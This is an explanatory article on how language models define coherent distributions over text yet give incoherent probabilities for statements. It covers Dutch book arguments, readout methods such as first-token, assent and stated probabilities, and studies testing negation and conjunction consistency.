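# Incoherent probabilities in language models and the difficulty of summing over continuations

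## What probability distribution does a language model define?

A language model assigns probabilities to text. The neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, and users often ask these chatbots how likely something is. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) lists natural disasters, major life events and economic outcomes as typical subjects. The answers can contradict one another. A model may give a statement a probability of 60% and then, in a fresh conversation, give its denial 50%, although the two should add up to 100%.

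Such contradictions are odd because a language model produces text by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next word. Those probabilities multiply into a single distribution over all possible texts, which cannot be inconsistent. The probability theory is elementary, but here it applies to two different kinds of thing, texts and statements.

### From the next token to the whole text

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed, finite list. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token on the list, and these probabilities sum to 1. The probability that token number i is xᵢ, given the tokens before it, is called the next-token conditional and written p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁). To write a sentence, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds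 it to the text and runs the network again.

Multiplying the conditionals along a text gives the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as the opening token, "cat" 0.01 after "The", and "sat" 0.1 after "The cat". Then the probability that a text opens with "The cat sat" is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005. The general form is the chain rule of probability:

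p(x₁…xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

The figure 0.00005 is the probability that a text opens with "The cat sat", so it also covers "The cat sat down" and every other text that begins this way. To give the complete text "The cat sat" its own probability, the model needs a way to mark where a text ends, so its list of tokens includes an end-of-text token, which readers never see. The probability of a complete text is the product above times the probability of the end-of-text token after the last word. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, note that many authors wrongly drop this last factor to keep their formulas short. Without it, the probabilities of all texts would add up to more than 1, because each text's probability would also include the longer texts that begin with it.

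A language model can in principle assign some of its probability to texts that never end. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the letter b is always followed by another b, so a text that reaches a b never ends, and the finite texts together get only 1/3 of the probability. The same paper proves that transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, always assign zero total probability to endless texts.

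If generation ends with probability 1, the products of next-token conditional probabilities for all complete texts sum to 1 and form the joint distribution over texts. Conversely, Cotterell and colleagues point out that every valid distribution over finite texts factorises into next-token conditional probabilities, so defining a distribution one token at a time excludes none of them. A user's prompt is a prefix, and any text that could follow it is a continuation. Applying the chain rule from the end of the prompt gives the probability of each continuation given the prompt.

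### Events in a two-letter language

We can illustrate the uses of such a distribution with a toy model in which every text is two letters, each a or b, followed by the end-of-text token. The first letter is a with probability p(a) = 0.6. The second is a with probability p(a | a) = 0.5 if the first was a, and p(a | b) = 0.2 if the first was b. The chain rule then gives the probability of each text.

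| Text | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| ab | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| ba | 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.08 |
| bb | 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.32 |

An event is a set of texts. The event "the second letter is a" is the set containing aa and ba, and its probability is 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. A probability computed by summing the joint distribution over all texts in an event is called a marginal.

The model does not store the probability that the second letter is a, 0.38. It gives the probability of an a after each possible first letter, and the marginal is the average of these, weighted by how likely each first letter is: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2. This is the law of total probability. The probability that the first letter is a needs no sum, because the network outputs it directly. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026)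 defines the probability of a prefix as a marginal too, a sum over everything that could follow, but the chain rule gives that sum with one multiplication per token. For most other events the terms have to be added explicitly, and with real texts their number soon becomes unmanageable.

A conditional probability is a ratio of two marginals, the probability that both events happen divided by the probability of the given event. If the first letter is a, the second is a with probability 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, which matches the conditional probability the network originally gave. The same method gives the probability of an earlier letter given a later one. If the second letter is a, the first was a with probability 0.30 / 0.38, or about 0.79. The network never computes this probability when it generates text, but its conditionals determine it.

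Mathematicians ask three things of a probability distribution. No event may have a negative probability, the event that covers every possibility must have probability 1, and if two events cannot happen together, the probability that one or the other happens must be the sum of their probabilities. These are the probability axioms. (For infinitely many texts the last one has to hold for infinite lists of events as well.)

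The toy model must satisfy the probability axioms. Its probabilities are never negative because they are products of numbers that are never negative. They sum to 1 because each conditional distribution sums to 1. The texts that begin with a have total probability 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.6, those that begin with b have 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4, and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Additivity holds because events that cannot happen together have no text in common, so no text is counted twice. For example, "the second letter is a" has probability 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38 and "the text is bb" has probability 0.32. The probability that one or the other happens is the sum over all three texts, 0.30 + 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.70, which equals 0.38 + 0.32.

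A language model's distribution obeys the probability axioms whatever its particular probabilities are and however good the model is. Even a transformer with random weights, which writes only gibberish, defines such a distribution. For any event in a model's texts, such as a reply containing the word "rain", the probabilities that it does and does not occur add up to exactly 1.

### Probabilities for statements

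When people ask a chatbot how likely rain is, they want to know about the weather. Their question is about a proposition, which is true or false however it is worded. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the axioms for credences in the same form as for events. No credence is negative, a tautology gets 1, and if two propositions are incompatible, the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of the credences in each.

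A set of credences is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Checking this starts with listing every possible outcome in enough detail to determine whether each proposition is true. Andrews and Sarkar use the standard term, atoms, for these outcomes. For the question of who wins a football match, the atoms are a home win, a draw and an away win. The credences are coherent if one can assign the atoms nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so that each proposition's credence equals the total weight of the atoms in which it is true.

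Most tests of language models check particular consequences of the axioms. Four of them do most of the work.

| Rule | Requirement | In the football match |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | "The home side wins" and "the home side does not win" sum to 1 |
| Partition | If exactly one of several propositions must be true, their probabilities sum to 1 | Home win, draw and away win sum to 1 |
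| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no greater than P(A) or P(B), and equals P(A) × P(B given A) | "The home side wins in the rain" is no likelier than "the home side wins" |
| Monotonicity | If A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | "The home side wins by two goals" is no likelier than "the home side wins" |

A and not-A are incompatible and one of them must be true, so by additivity their credences sum to 1. The same argument extends to partitions with more propositions. For monotonicity, suppose A entails B. Then B splits into A and "B without A", and since "B without A" cannot have a negative probability, B is at least as probable as A. The inequality in the conjunction rule is a special case, because "A and B" entails A. The rule's equation is the definition of conditional probability, rearranged.

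Credences can pass such checks pair by pair and still be incoherent as a set. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each have a 0.5 chance of coming to dinner, and someone assigns 0.9 to each of the claims "exactly one of Ann and Ben comes", "exactly one of Ben and Cleo comes" and "exactly one of Ann and Cleo comes". Each of these probabilities is possible on its own. But no matter who comes, at most two of the claims can be true, so their probabilities can sum to at most 2. Here they sum to 2.7, so no distribution over the guests produces them.

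Coherence is also a weaker requirement than accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but coherent.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

The classical test for coherence uses money. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in the 1920s, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it into a theory. De Finetti identified a person's credence in a proposition with the price at which that person would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Someone with a credence of 0.6, for example, considers 60 cents a fair price whether buying or selling.

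If someone has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A, a bookmaker can sell them both tickets, for 60 cents and 50 cents, and take in $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the bookmaker hands back $1 and keeps 10 cents whether A is true or false. A set of bets that loses someone money at their own prices whatever happens is called a Dutch book. If the credences were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets for a total of 90 cents and collect $1.

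By de Finetti's theorem, credences in finitely many propositions are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists. Coherence rules out a Dutch book for a simple reason. If the credences come from a single distribution, then under that distribution every ticket pays on average exactly what it costs, and so does any bundle of tickets. A bundle that made a profit in every possible outcome would also make a profit on average, so no such bundle exists.

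The other half is that incoherent credences always let the bookmaker guarantee a profit. For example, credences of 0.3 in a home win, 0.3 in a draw and only 0.5 in "home win or draw" violate additivity. The bookmaker sells the two single tickets for a total of 60 cents and buys the combined one for 50. After a home win or a draw, the bookmaker pays out $1 and receives $1. After an away win, no ticket pays. The bookmaker therefore keeps 10 cents in all three cases. The same method works in the dinner guest example, since three tickets at 90 cents bring in $2.70 and at most two of them pay $1. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) works through a proof of both halves with explicit bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Lehman and Kemeny with independently proving the first half, that coherent credences are safe from a guaranteed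 loss, in 1955.

Philosophers dispute what a Dutch book proves about rationality. A person with incoherent credences can decline to bet, and the encyclopedia's entry observes that reversing the direction of the same bets would guarantee that person a gain. The dispute matters less for testing a language model, because nobody has to place the bets. Andrews and Sarkar use the theorem to measure incoherence. They compute the arbitrage profit, the largest gain per unit staked that a Dutch book guarantees, which is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. For 0.6 and 0.5, with half a unit on each ticket, the profit is 0.05. This is also the distance to the nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45, which lowers each number by 0.05 so that they sum to 1. The calculation requires only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the events, not their outcomes.

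### The puzzle

Language models often fail these tests. Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen of them for the probabilities of related stock-market events, and all fifteen gave answers that allowed a guaranteed profit on average, though its size varied enormously. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B, a model with publicly available weights, 480 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asked whether it was true that a given label applied to a text, and the other asked whether it was true that the label did not apply. When they used the next-token probability of "yes", rescaled so that "yes" and "no" summed to 1, the sum of the two answers in a pair differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. When they asked the model to write its probabilities as numbers, the average difference was 0.122.

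Of the seven frontier models tested in *Latent Coherence* (2026), two were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average. Three remained incoherent even after a correction for the noise from rewording a question.

Every transformer in these tests defines a coherent joint distribution over texts by construction, for the same reasons as the two-letter model. The probabilities for statements come from the same network, through texts about those statements, but in many cases no single distribution over the statements is consistent with them.

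## How can a coherent distribution over text give incoherent probabilities for statements?

A language model's probabilities for events in texts, such as "the reply begins with 'yes'", obey the probability axioms. Getting a probability for a statement such as "it will rain" requires a readout, a procedure that converts probabilities of texts into a probability for the statement, and this conversion introduces the contradictions.

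### Two questions, four transcripts

Suppose every text a model produces is a question followed by a one-word answer. In half the texts, the question is "Is it raining?", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. In the other half, the question is "Is it not raining?", and the model gives "yes", which now means that it is dry, a probability of 0.6. The chain rule gives the probability of each text.

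| Question | Answer | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it raining? | yes | 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Is it raining? | no | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Is it not raining? | yes | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Is it not raining? | no | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |

The four probabilities sum to 1, and the probabilities of all events made up of these transcripts obey the axioms. For instance, the answer is "yes" with probability 0.65 and "no" with probability 0.35. But if we take the probability of "yes" given each question as the model's credence, we get 0.7 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, which sum to 1.3.

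The two numbers are conditional on different prefixes. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" must sum to 1 after "Is it raining?" and also after "Is it not raining?", but no axiom relates the probabilities after one question to those after the other. If we replace 0.7 and 0.6 with any p and q between 0 and 1, the probabilities of the four transcripts still sum to 1, because 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) + 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 1. The implied credences can therefore sum to anything from 0 to 2.

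The probabilities can be incoherent even when every answer is true. Suppose people ask "Is it raining?" mostly when they hear something on the roof, and "Is it not raining?" mostly when they see someone leave without an umbrella. With truthful answers, it is raining in the first and last transcripts, which have a total probability of 0.55, and dry in the other two, which have 0.45, so the probabilities of rain and dry weather sum to 1. The 0.7 is the probability of rain given that somebody asked the first question, and the 0.6 is the probability of dry weather given that somebody asked the second. In real text, a question is evidence about the situation in which someone asks it, so a model that reproduced these truthful transcripts perfectly would still give 0.7 and 0.6.

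Putting both questions into one text would not help, because a model can still give positive probability to a transcript in which someone answers "yes" to both. The probability axioms for texts do not depend on what the words mean.

### Four readouts

The oldest way to get a probability for a statement from a language model is to compute the likelihood of the sentence itself. One multiplies the next-token conditional probabilities along "It is raining", then does the same for "It is not raining". Each result is the model's probability that someone writes those words in that place. The numbers are tiny, perhaps 0.00004 and 0.00001, and longer sentences usually get smaller ones, regardless of their meaning.

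*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) proves that the likelihood a model assigns to a sentence cannot be a coherent probability that the sentence is true. A sentence and its negation are two strings among many, so their likelihoods sum to less than 1 as soon as any other string has positive probability. Every sentence of the form "not (Q and not Q)" should have probability 1, but there are many such sentences, and their likelihoods can sum to at most 1. The paper concludes that language models must produce "strong hallucinations", meaning answers that could not be true whatever the facts. That conclusion assumes that a sentence's likelihood is the model's degree of belief in it. Without this assumption, the proof is a good reason not to use likelihood as a readout of belief, but it doesn't establish whether the model's answers contradict each other.

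Dividing the likelihoods of a statement and its negation by their sum turns 0.00004 and 0.00001 into 0.8 and 0.2. But this forces the two to add up to 1, so every model passes the negation test on that pair. The ratio still reflects what people choose to mention. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) cites a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of yellow ones.

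Li and colleagues used the first-token readout, which is the next-token probability of "yes" after a question, rescaled against "no". It measures how likely a reply is to begin with "yes" rather than "no". The 1.3 in the transcripts comes from this readout. The readout has two weaknesses of its own, because a reply may express agreement in other words or avoid the question.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, deal with both in a definition of credence that they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They start from the set of all assent sequences, which are the ways of agreeing, whether one token long or several: "yes", "sure", "I couldn't agree more". The assent probability of a proposition p is the sum

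as(p) = Σ P(s | "Is it the case that p?"), over all assent sequences s.

The dissent probability ds(p) is the same sum over "no", "never" and the other ways of disagreeing. The credence is the share of assent among the replies that do either:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model is asked whether it is raining and gives "Yes." a probability of 0.30, "Yeah." 0.05, "It is." 0.10, "No." 0.12 and "It isn't." 0.03. The other 0.40 goes to replies such as "I can't see outside." The assenting replies total as(p) = 0.45 and the dissenting replies total ds(p) = 0.15, so the credence is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The first-token readout, which Hofweber and colleagues call the Yes-No approximation, gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.12), or about 0.71. The difference between the two for a real model has to be measured.

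Hofweber and colleagues leave replies such as "I am quite sure that it is raining" out of the sum. A speaker should say "quite sure" only if their credence is high, and checking whether a model does this would be circular if the expression helped to determine its credence. Their definition also doesn't require coherence. A rational believer's assent to not-p should equal their dissent from p, but a model that violates this equality still has credences by their definition, and the violation counts against its rationality. The definition covers only what they call revealed belief, and it would fail for a model that could lie.

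Dividing the probability of assent by the total for assent and dissent can hide how small that total is. A model that assigns 0.003 to assent, 0.001 to dissent and the remaining 0.996 to refusals has a credence of 0.75. The list of sequences that express assent also has no natural end, so in practice the sum always leaves some out.

A stated probability is a number the model writes, such as "70%" in reply to "What is the probability that it is raining?" This number is different from the probability that the model writes that reply. For example, the model might write "70%" with a probability of 0.9 and "80%" with a probability of 0.1. The probability axioms constrain the 0.9 and the 0.1 but not the percentages in the text, so the model can answer "70%" for rain and "60%" for no rain while its distribution over texts remains coherent. The stated number may also come from habit, since people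 like round figures and a model that learned from their writing can reproduce the preference.

The last readout, the rollout frequency, is how often a statement is true in text sampled from the model. For example, we could prompt the model with "Weather diary, 3 May", sample 1,000 continuations, and count those in which it rains. If it rains in 420, stays dry in 180, and the other 400 don't mention the weather, the frequency of rain is 42% of all continuations, or 70% of the 600 that mention it. This frequency estimates a marginal of the model's distribution, and its error shrinks as the sample grows.

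Rollouts have an advantage over separate questions. If each sampled text settles every statement of interest without contradicting itself, the texts play the role of atoms. Each statement's frequency is the share of texts in which it is true, so the frequencies are coherent however many statements there are. This is guaranteed only if all the counts come from the same prefix and the same texts. Computing the frequency of rain among diaries that mention rain, and the frequency of wind among diaries that mention wind, removes the guarantee. The frequencies also still describe diaries rather than the weather itself. People are more likely to write about a storm than about an ordinary grey day, so a model that matches their diaries exactly will produce storms more often than they occur.

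### One answer in many wordings

Readouts that score particular replies share a problem: one answer can be worded in many ways. A reply to a question about a coin toss might be "heads" or "the coin landed on heads". These are separate texts, and any probability assigned to one is unavailable to the other. This is usually called surface-form competition. Suppose one answer has a total probability of 0.6, spread evenly over three wordings, and another has a single wording with a probability of 0.4. Each wording of the first answer has a probability of only 0.2, so choosing the most probable reply selects the second answer.

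Dixon (2026) gives a hospital example in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, where "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing for the patient. One prompt may give the two phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and another prompt with the same information may give them 0.20 and 0.40. The more probable phrase changes, but the total probability for "urgent" is 0.60 both times.

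The remedy is to add up the wordings. One specifies a map φ that assigns each reply w to a meaning, and defines the probability of a meaning y after a prompt x as

P(y | x) = Σ p(w | x), over all replies w with φ(w) = y.

The Minimal Assent Connection is a map of this kind with two meanings, assent and dissent. But the language model does not supply φ, so someone has to decide how φ should classify a reply such as "probably heads". Longer replies may also report several events at once.

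Leaving out wordings does more damage when little of the probability falls on recognisable answers. Let e be the total error from misassigned phrases and miscalculated phrase probabilities, and let m be the minimum total probability of recognisable answers. Dixon proves that if e is smaller than m, the absolute errors in the meanings' probabilities after rescaling sum to at most 2e/m. With e = 0.03, the bound is 0.075 when m = 0.8 and 0.30 when m = 0.2.

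Grouping determines the probability a model gives to a meaning after one particular prompt. In the rain example, "yes" and "no" are the only replies, so there is nothing left to group, and the sum is still 1.3. Dixon also notes that the grouped probabilities may still depend on the prompt's wording.

### Are token probabilities a model of the world?

Wagner and Abend argue against using token probabilities as probabilities of events in the world. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, a good model of text given the prompt "The coin landed on" will still match how often people write "heads" there, which need not be 70%. They also cite evidence that models favour heads even when the prompt says that the coin is fair.

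When a prompt asks for a prediction about a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, always answering "heads" is right 70% of the time. Answering "heads" on a random 70% of occasions and "tails" on the rest is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. So a model trained to answer correctly should put probability 1 on "heads", even if the network contains an accurate estimate of the coin's bias. The probability of the answer will match the probability of the event only if that estimate is correct and the model chooses its answers at random in proportion to it, but choosing this way is a bad policy for anyone who wants to be right. Wagner and Abend therefore think that researchers who call models "overconfident" because token probabilities exceed the share of correct answers are often comparing two quantities that need not agree.

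A model can have coherent estimates and still give incoherent readouts. Suppose its estimates for a football match are 0.4 for a home win, 0.3 for a draw and 0.3 for an away win, and it always gives the more likely answer to a yes/no question. It answers "no" when asked about each of the three outcomes, so the first-token readouts for "yes" are 0, 0 and 0, when they should sum to 1. The same model would pass the negation test, with a readout of 0 for "the home side wins" and 1 for "the home side does not win", although its estimates are 0.4 and 0.6.

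Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the probability, which they call second-order prediction. For the coin, "70%" is then the accurate answer, so training the model to be accurate also trains it to report the right probability. They concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability do not happen about 70% of the time. They see this as a shortcoming of today's models that better training can fix, whereas the mismatch with token probabilities comes from the training objective. Even with better training, the model would still state each probability in response to a separate prompt, so coherence between them would depend on how good the estimates are.

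The best reply to Wagner and Abend is that a measurement can be useful without being equal to the thing it measures. Dixon treats phrase probabilities as instrument readings. He groups them by meaning, fits a correction on cases where the right probabilities are known, and tests the result on held-out cases. In his illustration, the grouped probabilities are 0.60 for urgent, 0.25 for routine, 0.10 for insufficient information and 0.05 for everything else, which makes the case look clearly urgent. The correction changes them to 0.51 for urgent, 0.48 for routine and 0.01 for insufficient information, so urgent and routine are almost equally likely.

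Dixon tested the method on two small, older OpenAI models. For each he built 520 artificial scenarios with exactly known probabilities, fitted the correction on 240 of them and kept 100 for the final test. He reports that the method recovered the probabilities in the held-back cases and stayed largely stable under paraphrase, though the order of the evidence still affected the results. In a separate comparison on financial-market records, phrase probabilities agreed with the reference answers better than the numbers the same model wrote. Those answers came from a manual audit against fixed definitions, not from later market movements, so the comparison does not show that phrase probabilities forecast better. The result is also in tension with earlier work, cited by Wagner and Abend, in which stated probabilities were better calibrated than phrase probabilities.

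In his reply, Dixon concedes to Wagner and Abend that raw token probabilities are not probabilities of states of the world, but he defends their value as evidence. His experiments support this for narrow tasks with a fixed list of answers. However, correcting the raw probabilities requires cases with known probabilities, which nobody has for a one-off question about next year's economy.

### Consistency within the text probabilities

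The examples so far give no reason to doubt the text probabilities themselves. Two groups have tested these probabilities directly by computing the probability of the same words in different orders.

By the chain rule, the probability of two neighbouring words can be calculated in either order, so P(first) × P(second | first) must equal P(second) × P(first | second). Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, tested this on masked language models, an older type of network that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. They blanked out two adjacent words, had the model fill in the first, revealed it, and had the model fill in the second. Then they repeated the calculation in the opposite order.

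Suppose the text is "She drank ___ ___ every morning" and the missing words are "black coffee". With both words blank, a model might give "black" a probability of 0.2 in the first position, then give "coffee" 0.9 in the second once "black" is filled in. The product is 0.18. If the second position is filled first, the model might give "coffee" 0.4 and then "black" 0.3, for a product of 0.12. Both products should equal the probability of "black coffee", so no distribution over pairs of words could produce all four numbers.

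With V words to choose from, there are V² possible pairs, so specifying a distribution over them takes V² − 1 free numbers. Filling in a pair from left to right takes V − 1 numbers for the first word and V − 1 more for the second after each possible first word, for a total of (V − 1) + V(V − 1) = V² − 1. This is exactly enough to define a distribution, and any valid probabilities will define one. Filling in from right to left takes another V² − 1 numbers, all of which should follow from the first set. A masked model computes both sets, but nothing in its training forces them to agree.

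Wagner and colleagues ran the comparison on 18 models, using Wikipedia articles and about 2,000 news articles published after the models' training data ended. They tested whether the gap between the two orders, on a logarithmic scale, was symmetric around zero. All 18 models failed the test on Wikipedia, and 16 failed on news. Passing is only weak evidence of coherence, since a model with large errors in both directions would pass too. In the masked models, the typical gap was close to zero but varied widely between word pairs.

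Eleven of the 18 were autoregressive models, which write from left to right and are not designed to fill in blanks. For most of them, the experimenters had to write an instruction to supply a missing word. In their later paper, Wagner and Abend themselves call that comparison unwarranted, because following an instruction means giving the best answer. In their example, a model given only the opening "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" about as often as writers do, but a model asked which word is most likely to follow should answer "are" every time. So for these eleven models, the gap is between replies to different prompts, much as in the rain example.

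In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoided instructions by training separate models to read text in different orders. They measured perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens with probability P, the perplexity is exp(−(1/n) ln P), and lower is better. They prove that for any single distribution, the perplexity is the same whatever order the tokens are predicted in. Each token's conditional probability is the probability of the tokens so far, including the new one, divided by the probability without it. Multiplying these conditionals cancels every intermediate term and leaves only the probability of the whole text.

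The two-letter language from earlier illustrates the proof. The text "ab" had probability 0.30 when computed from left to right. From right to left, the last letter is b with probability 0.62, and given that, the first letter is a with probability 0.30 / 0.62. These multiply to 0.30, so the perplexity is about 1.83 in both directions.

Luo and colleagues then trained 27 GPT-2-style models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. The models came in three sizes and read the tokens forwards, backwards or in a fixed scrambled order, with three random starting points for each combination. All the models used the same tokeniser and the same passages, whereas earlier studies of this kind had often compared different texts by accident, for instance by building a new tokeniser from reversed text. If every model had learned the true distribution of the papers exactly, all 27 would have had the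 same perplexity on any given text.

On 9,413 held-back passages, the forward models had consistently lower perplexity than the backward models, although largely the same passages were hard for both, with a correlation above 0.99. The gap grew with model size, from 0.19 standard deviations in the smallest models to 0.67 in the largest. Models trained on scrambled text did worse than both by more than two standard deviations. Luo and colleagues trace the differences to attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. Attention gives more weight to certain positions, such as nearby tokens, and scrambling moves words that belong together away from each other.

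The models' disagreement does not contradict the chain rule, which relates the conditionals of one distribution. The 27 models define 27 distributions, each coherent, and their disagreement shows that at least most of them learned the statistics of the papers imperfectly. A forward model also has backward conditionals, which agree with its forward ones by definition. Luo and colleagues trained separate models because the network does not output these backward conditionals, and estimating them for a large body of text would have taken too much computation.

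## Do models' probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one?

The most direct check on a model's probabilities for statements is to ask separately for the probability of a statement and of its negation, then add the two answers. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used a wider set of checks. They asked for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A or B" and similar combinations, but never for "not A" alone. Their results still help explain what a negation test can miss.

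### Answers pulled towards one half

The four models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. Each received 24 pairs of events set in 2025, half about the weather on a random day in England and half about political and economic developments, such as Greece leaving the EU. It had to reply with a number between 0 and 1. Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into eight expressions that equal zero for any coherent set of probabilities. Two of them are

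Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

Z₁ adds two probabilities and subtracts two, while Z₃ adds two and subtracts only one. When psychologists put such questions to people, balanced expressions like Z₁ average about zero, those with one extra added term average above zero, and those with two extra average about twice as high. All four models showed the same pattern. The deviations were smaller in the larger models and when the model always gave its most probable reply, but no model was fully coherent.

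Answers that lean towards 0.5 would produce this pattern. The Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement that Zhu had developed with other colleagues, explains why they might. A person imagines N cases, counts those in which the event happens, and combines the count with a prior that favours middling probabilities. If the event's underlying probability is θ and β is the strength of the prior, the average answer is

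(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, so an event with an underlying probability of 0.9 gets 0.82 and one with 0.1 gets 0.18. Every answer contains the same extra 0.1. These extras cancel in Z₁, but one is left over in Z₃, so Z₃ averages 0.1 instead of zero. Someone who imagines no cases answers 0.5 to everything, which makes Z₃ 0.5.

The average answers for a statement and its negation are 0.8θ + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1, which sum to exactly 1. A model whose answers all shrink towards 0.5 in this way therefore passes the negation test and balanced checks like Z₁, and fails only unbalanced checks like Z₃.

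Zhu and Griffiths also asked the models each question five times, sampling the replies at random. The answers varied most for events whose average estimate was near 0.5 and least for those near 0 or 1, so a graph of variance against mean is an upside-down U. People's repeated judgements show the same pattern. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this shape because the variance of a count from N samples is Nθ(1 − θ), which is greatest at θ = 0.5. In larger models the curve was lower and wider, as the theory predicts for more samples and a weaker prior.

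To explain why a language model would behave this way, the paper turns to a second theorem of de Finetti's, about exchangeable sequences, whose probability does not depend on the order of their items. For such sequences, the probability of the next item can be written as an average over a hidden quantity θ:

p(next | prompt) = ∫ p(next | θ) p(θ | prompt) dθ

This has the form of Bayesian inference, with the prompt as evidence about θ. Zhu and Griffiths interpret θ as the underlying probability of the event in the question, and the number the model writes as an estimate of it. They concede that the assumption may not strictly hold for tokens, and propose it as an approximation at the level of meaning. They also concede that the models' answers fit a rival theory equally well, in which people start from coherent probabilities and random noise distorts them. The pattern in the answers is well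 supported for these four models, but the Bayesian explanation is a conjecture, because nothing in the formula makes θ the probability that Greece leaves the EU.

### Ten questions about one item

Li and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3.8-27B is mainly about negation. They used 160 items, each with three labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 of the items, the labels describe how a hypothesis relates to a premise. In one, the premise is that routine screening for substance abuse will require emergency doctors to feel responsible for the problem, and the hypothesis is that routine screening does nothing to prevent it. Of 100 people who labelled this item, 60 chose "contradiction", 37 "neutral" and 3 "entailment". The other 60 items each contain a medical research question and passages from a study, with the labels "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive".

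Each item came with ten questions. For each of the three labels X, one question asked whether the item's label was X, another whether it was not X, and a third whether it was one of the other two. The tenth question asked which label applied. Every question defined the labels and stated that exactly one was correct, so the relations between the ten answers followed from the text alone.

Li and colleagues put the same questions to Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. They call such a system a typed-decision model. TypeSafe says it trained Jev to make calibrated decisions. The table compares the answers to the 480 pairs of "is X" and "is not X", counting a probability above 0.5 as "yes" and one below 0.5 as "no".

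| | Qwen3.8-27B, first token | Qwen3.8-27B, stated | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 | 0.064 |
| Average sum | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 66.5% | 11.9% | 19.0% |
| Pairs with "no" to both questions | 196 | 10 | 1 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both questions | 4 | 47 | 31 |

Qwen's two readouts err in opposite directions on the same questions, even though both come from the same network. Li and colleagues conclude that part of the incoherence comes from the readout rather than from any underlying judgement.

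The first-token probabilities of "yes" are too low, especially for statements that a label does not apply. For the label "entailment", Qwen's average probability of "yes" was 0.11 when asked whether the label applied and 0.42 when asked whether it did not, a total of 0.53. Always giving the likelier answer cannot explain this, because a model that did so would answer "yes" to one question in every pair. The word "not" is not the main difficulty either, because Qwen's average probability of "yes" fell from 0.50 to 0.43 when the question named the other two labels instead of using "not". Both averages should have been 0.67.

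The stated probabilities are coherent more often, partly because Qwen used so few numbers. Its 960 answers took only eight different values, and 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of them. If a model gives 0.95 to a statement and 0.05 to its negation, or the reverse, the two add up to 1 without any fine judgement of probability, but if it gives both 0.95, they add up to 1.90. This is how the sums of Qwen's stated probabilities could be off by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's and still have twice the average error.

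### Confidence, double negatives and noise

A model that gives probabilities near 0 and 1 leaves little room for small errors, so it could look more coherent just because it is more confident. Li and colleagues therefore compared the 253 pairs in which Jev and Qwen's first-token readout gave similar probabilities to "the label is X". Jev's average error on these pairs was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, so the gap was as large as before. Jev's error was 0.142 where its answer was closest to 0.5, and it fell to 0.018 where its answer was furthest from 0.5. Qwen's error did not shrink with confidence, because in many of its most confident pairs it gave a probability near 0 to "the label is X" but well below 1 to "the label is not X".

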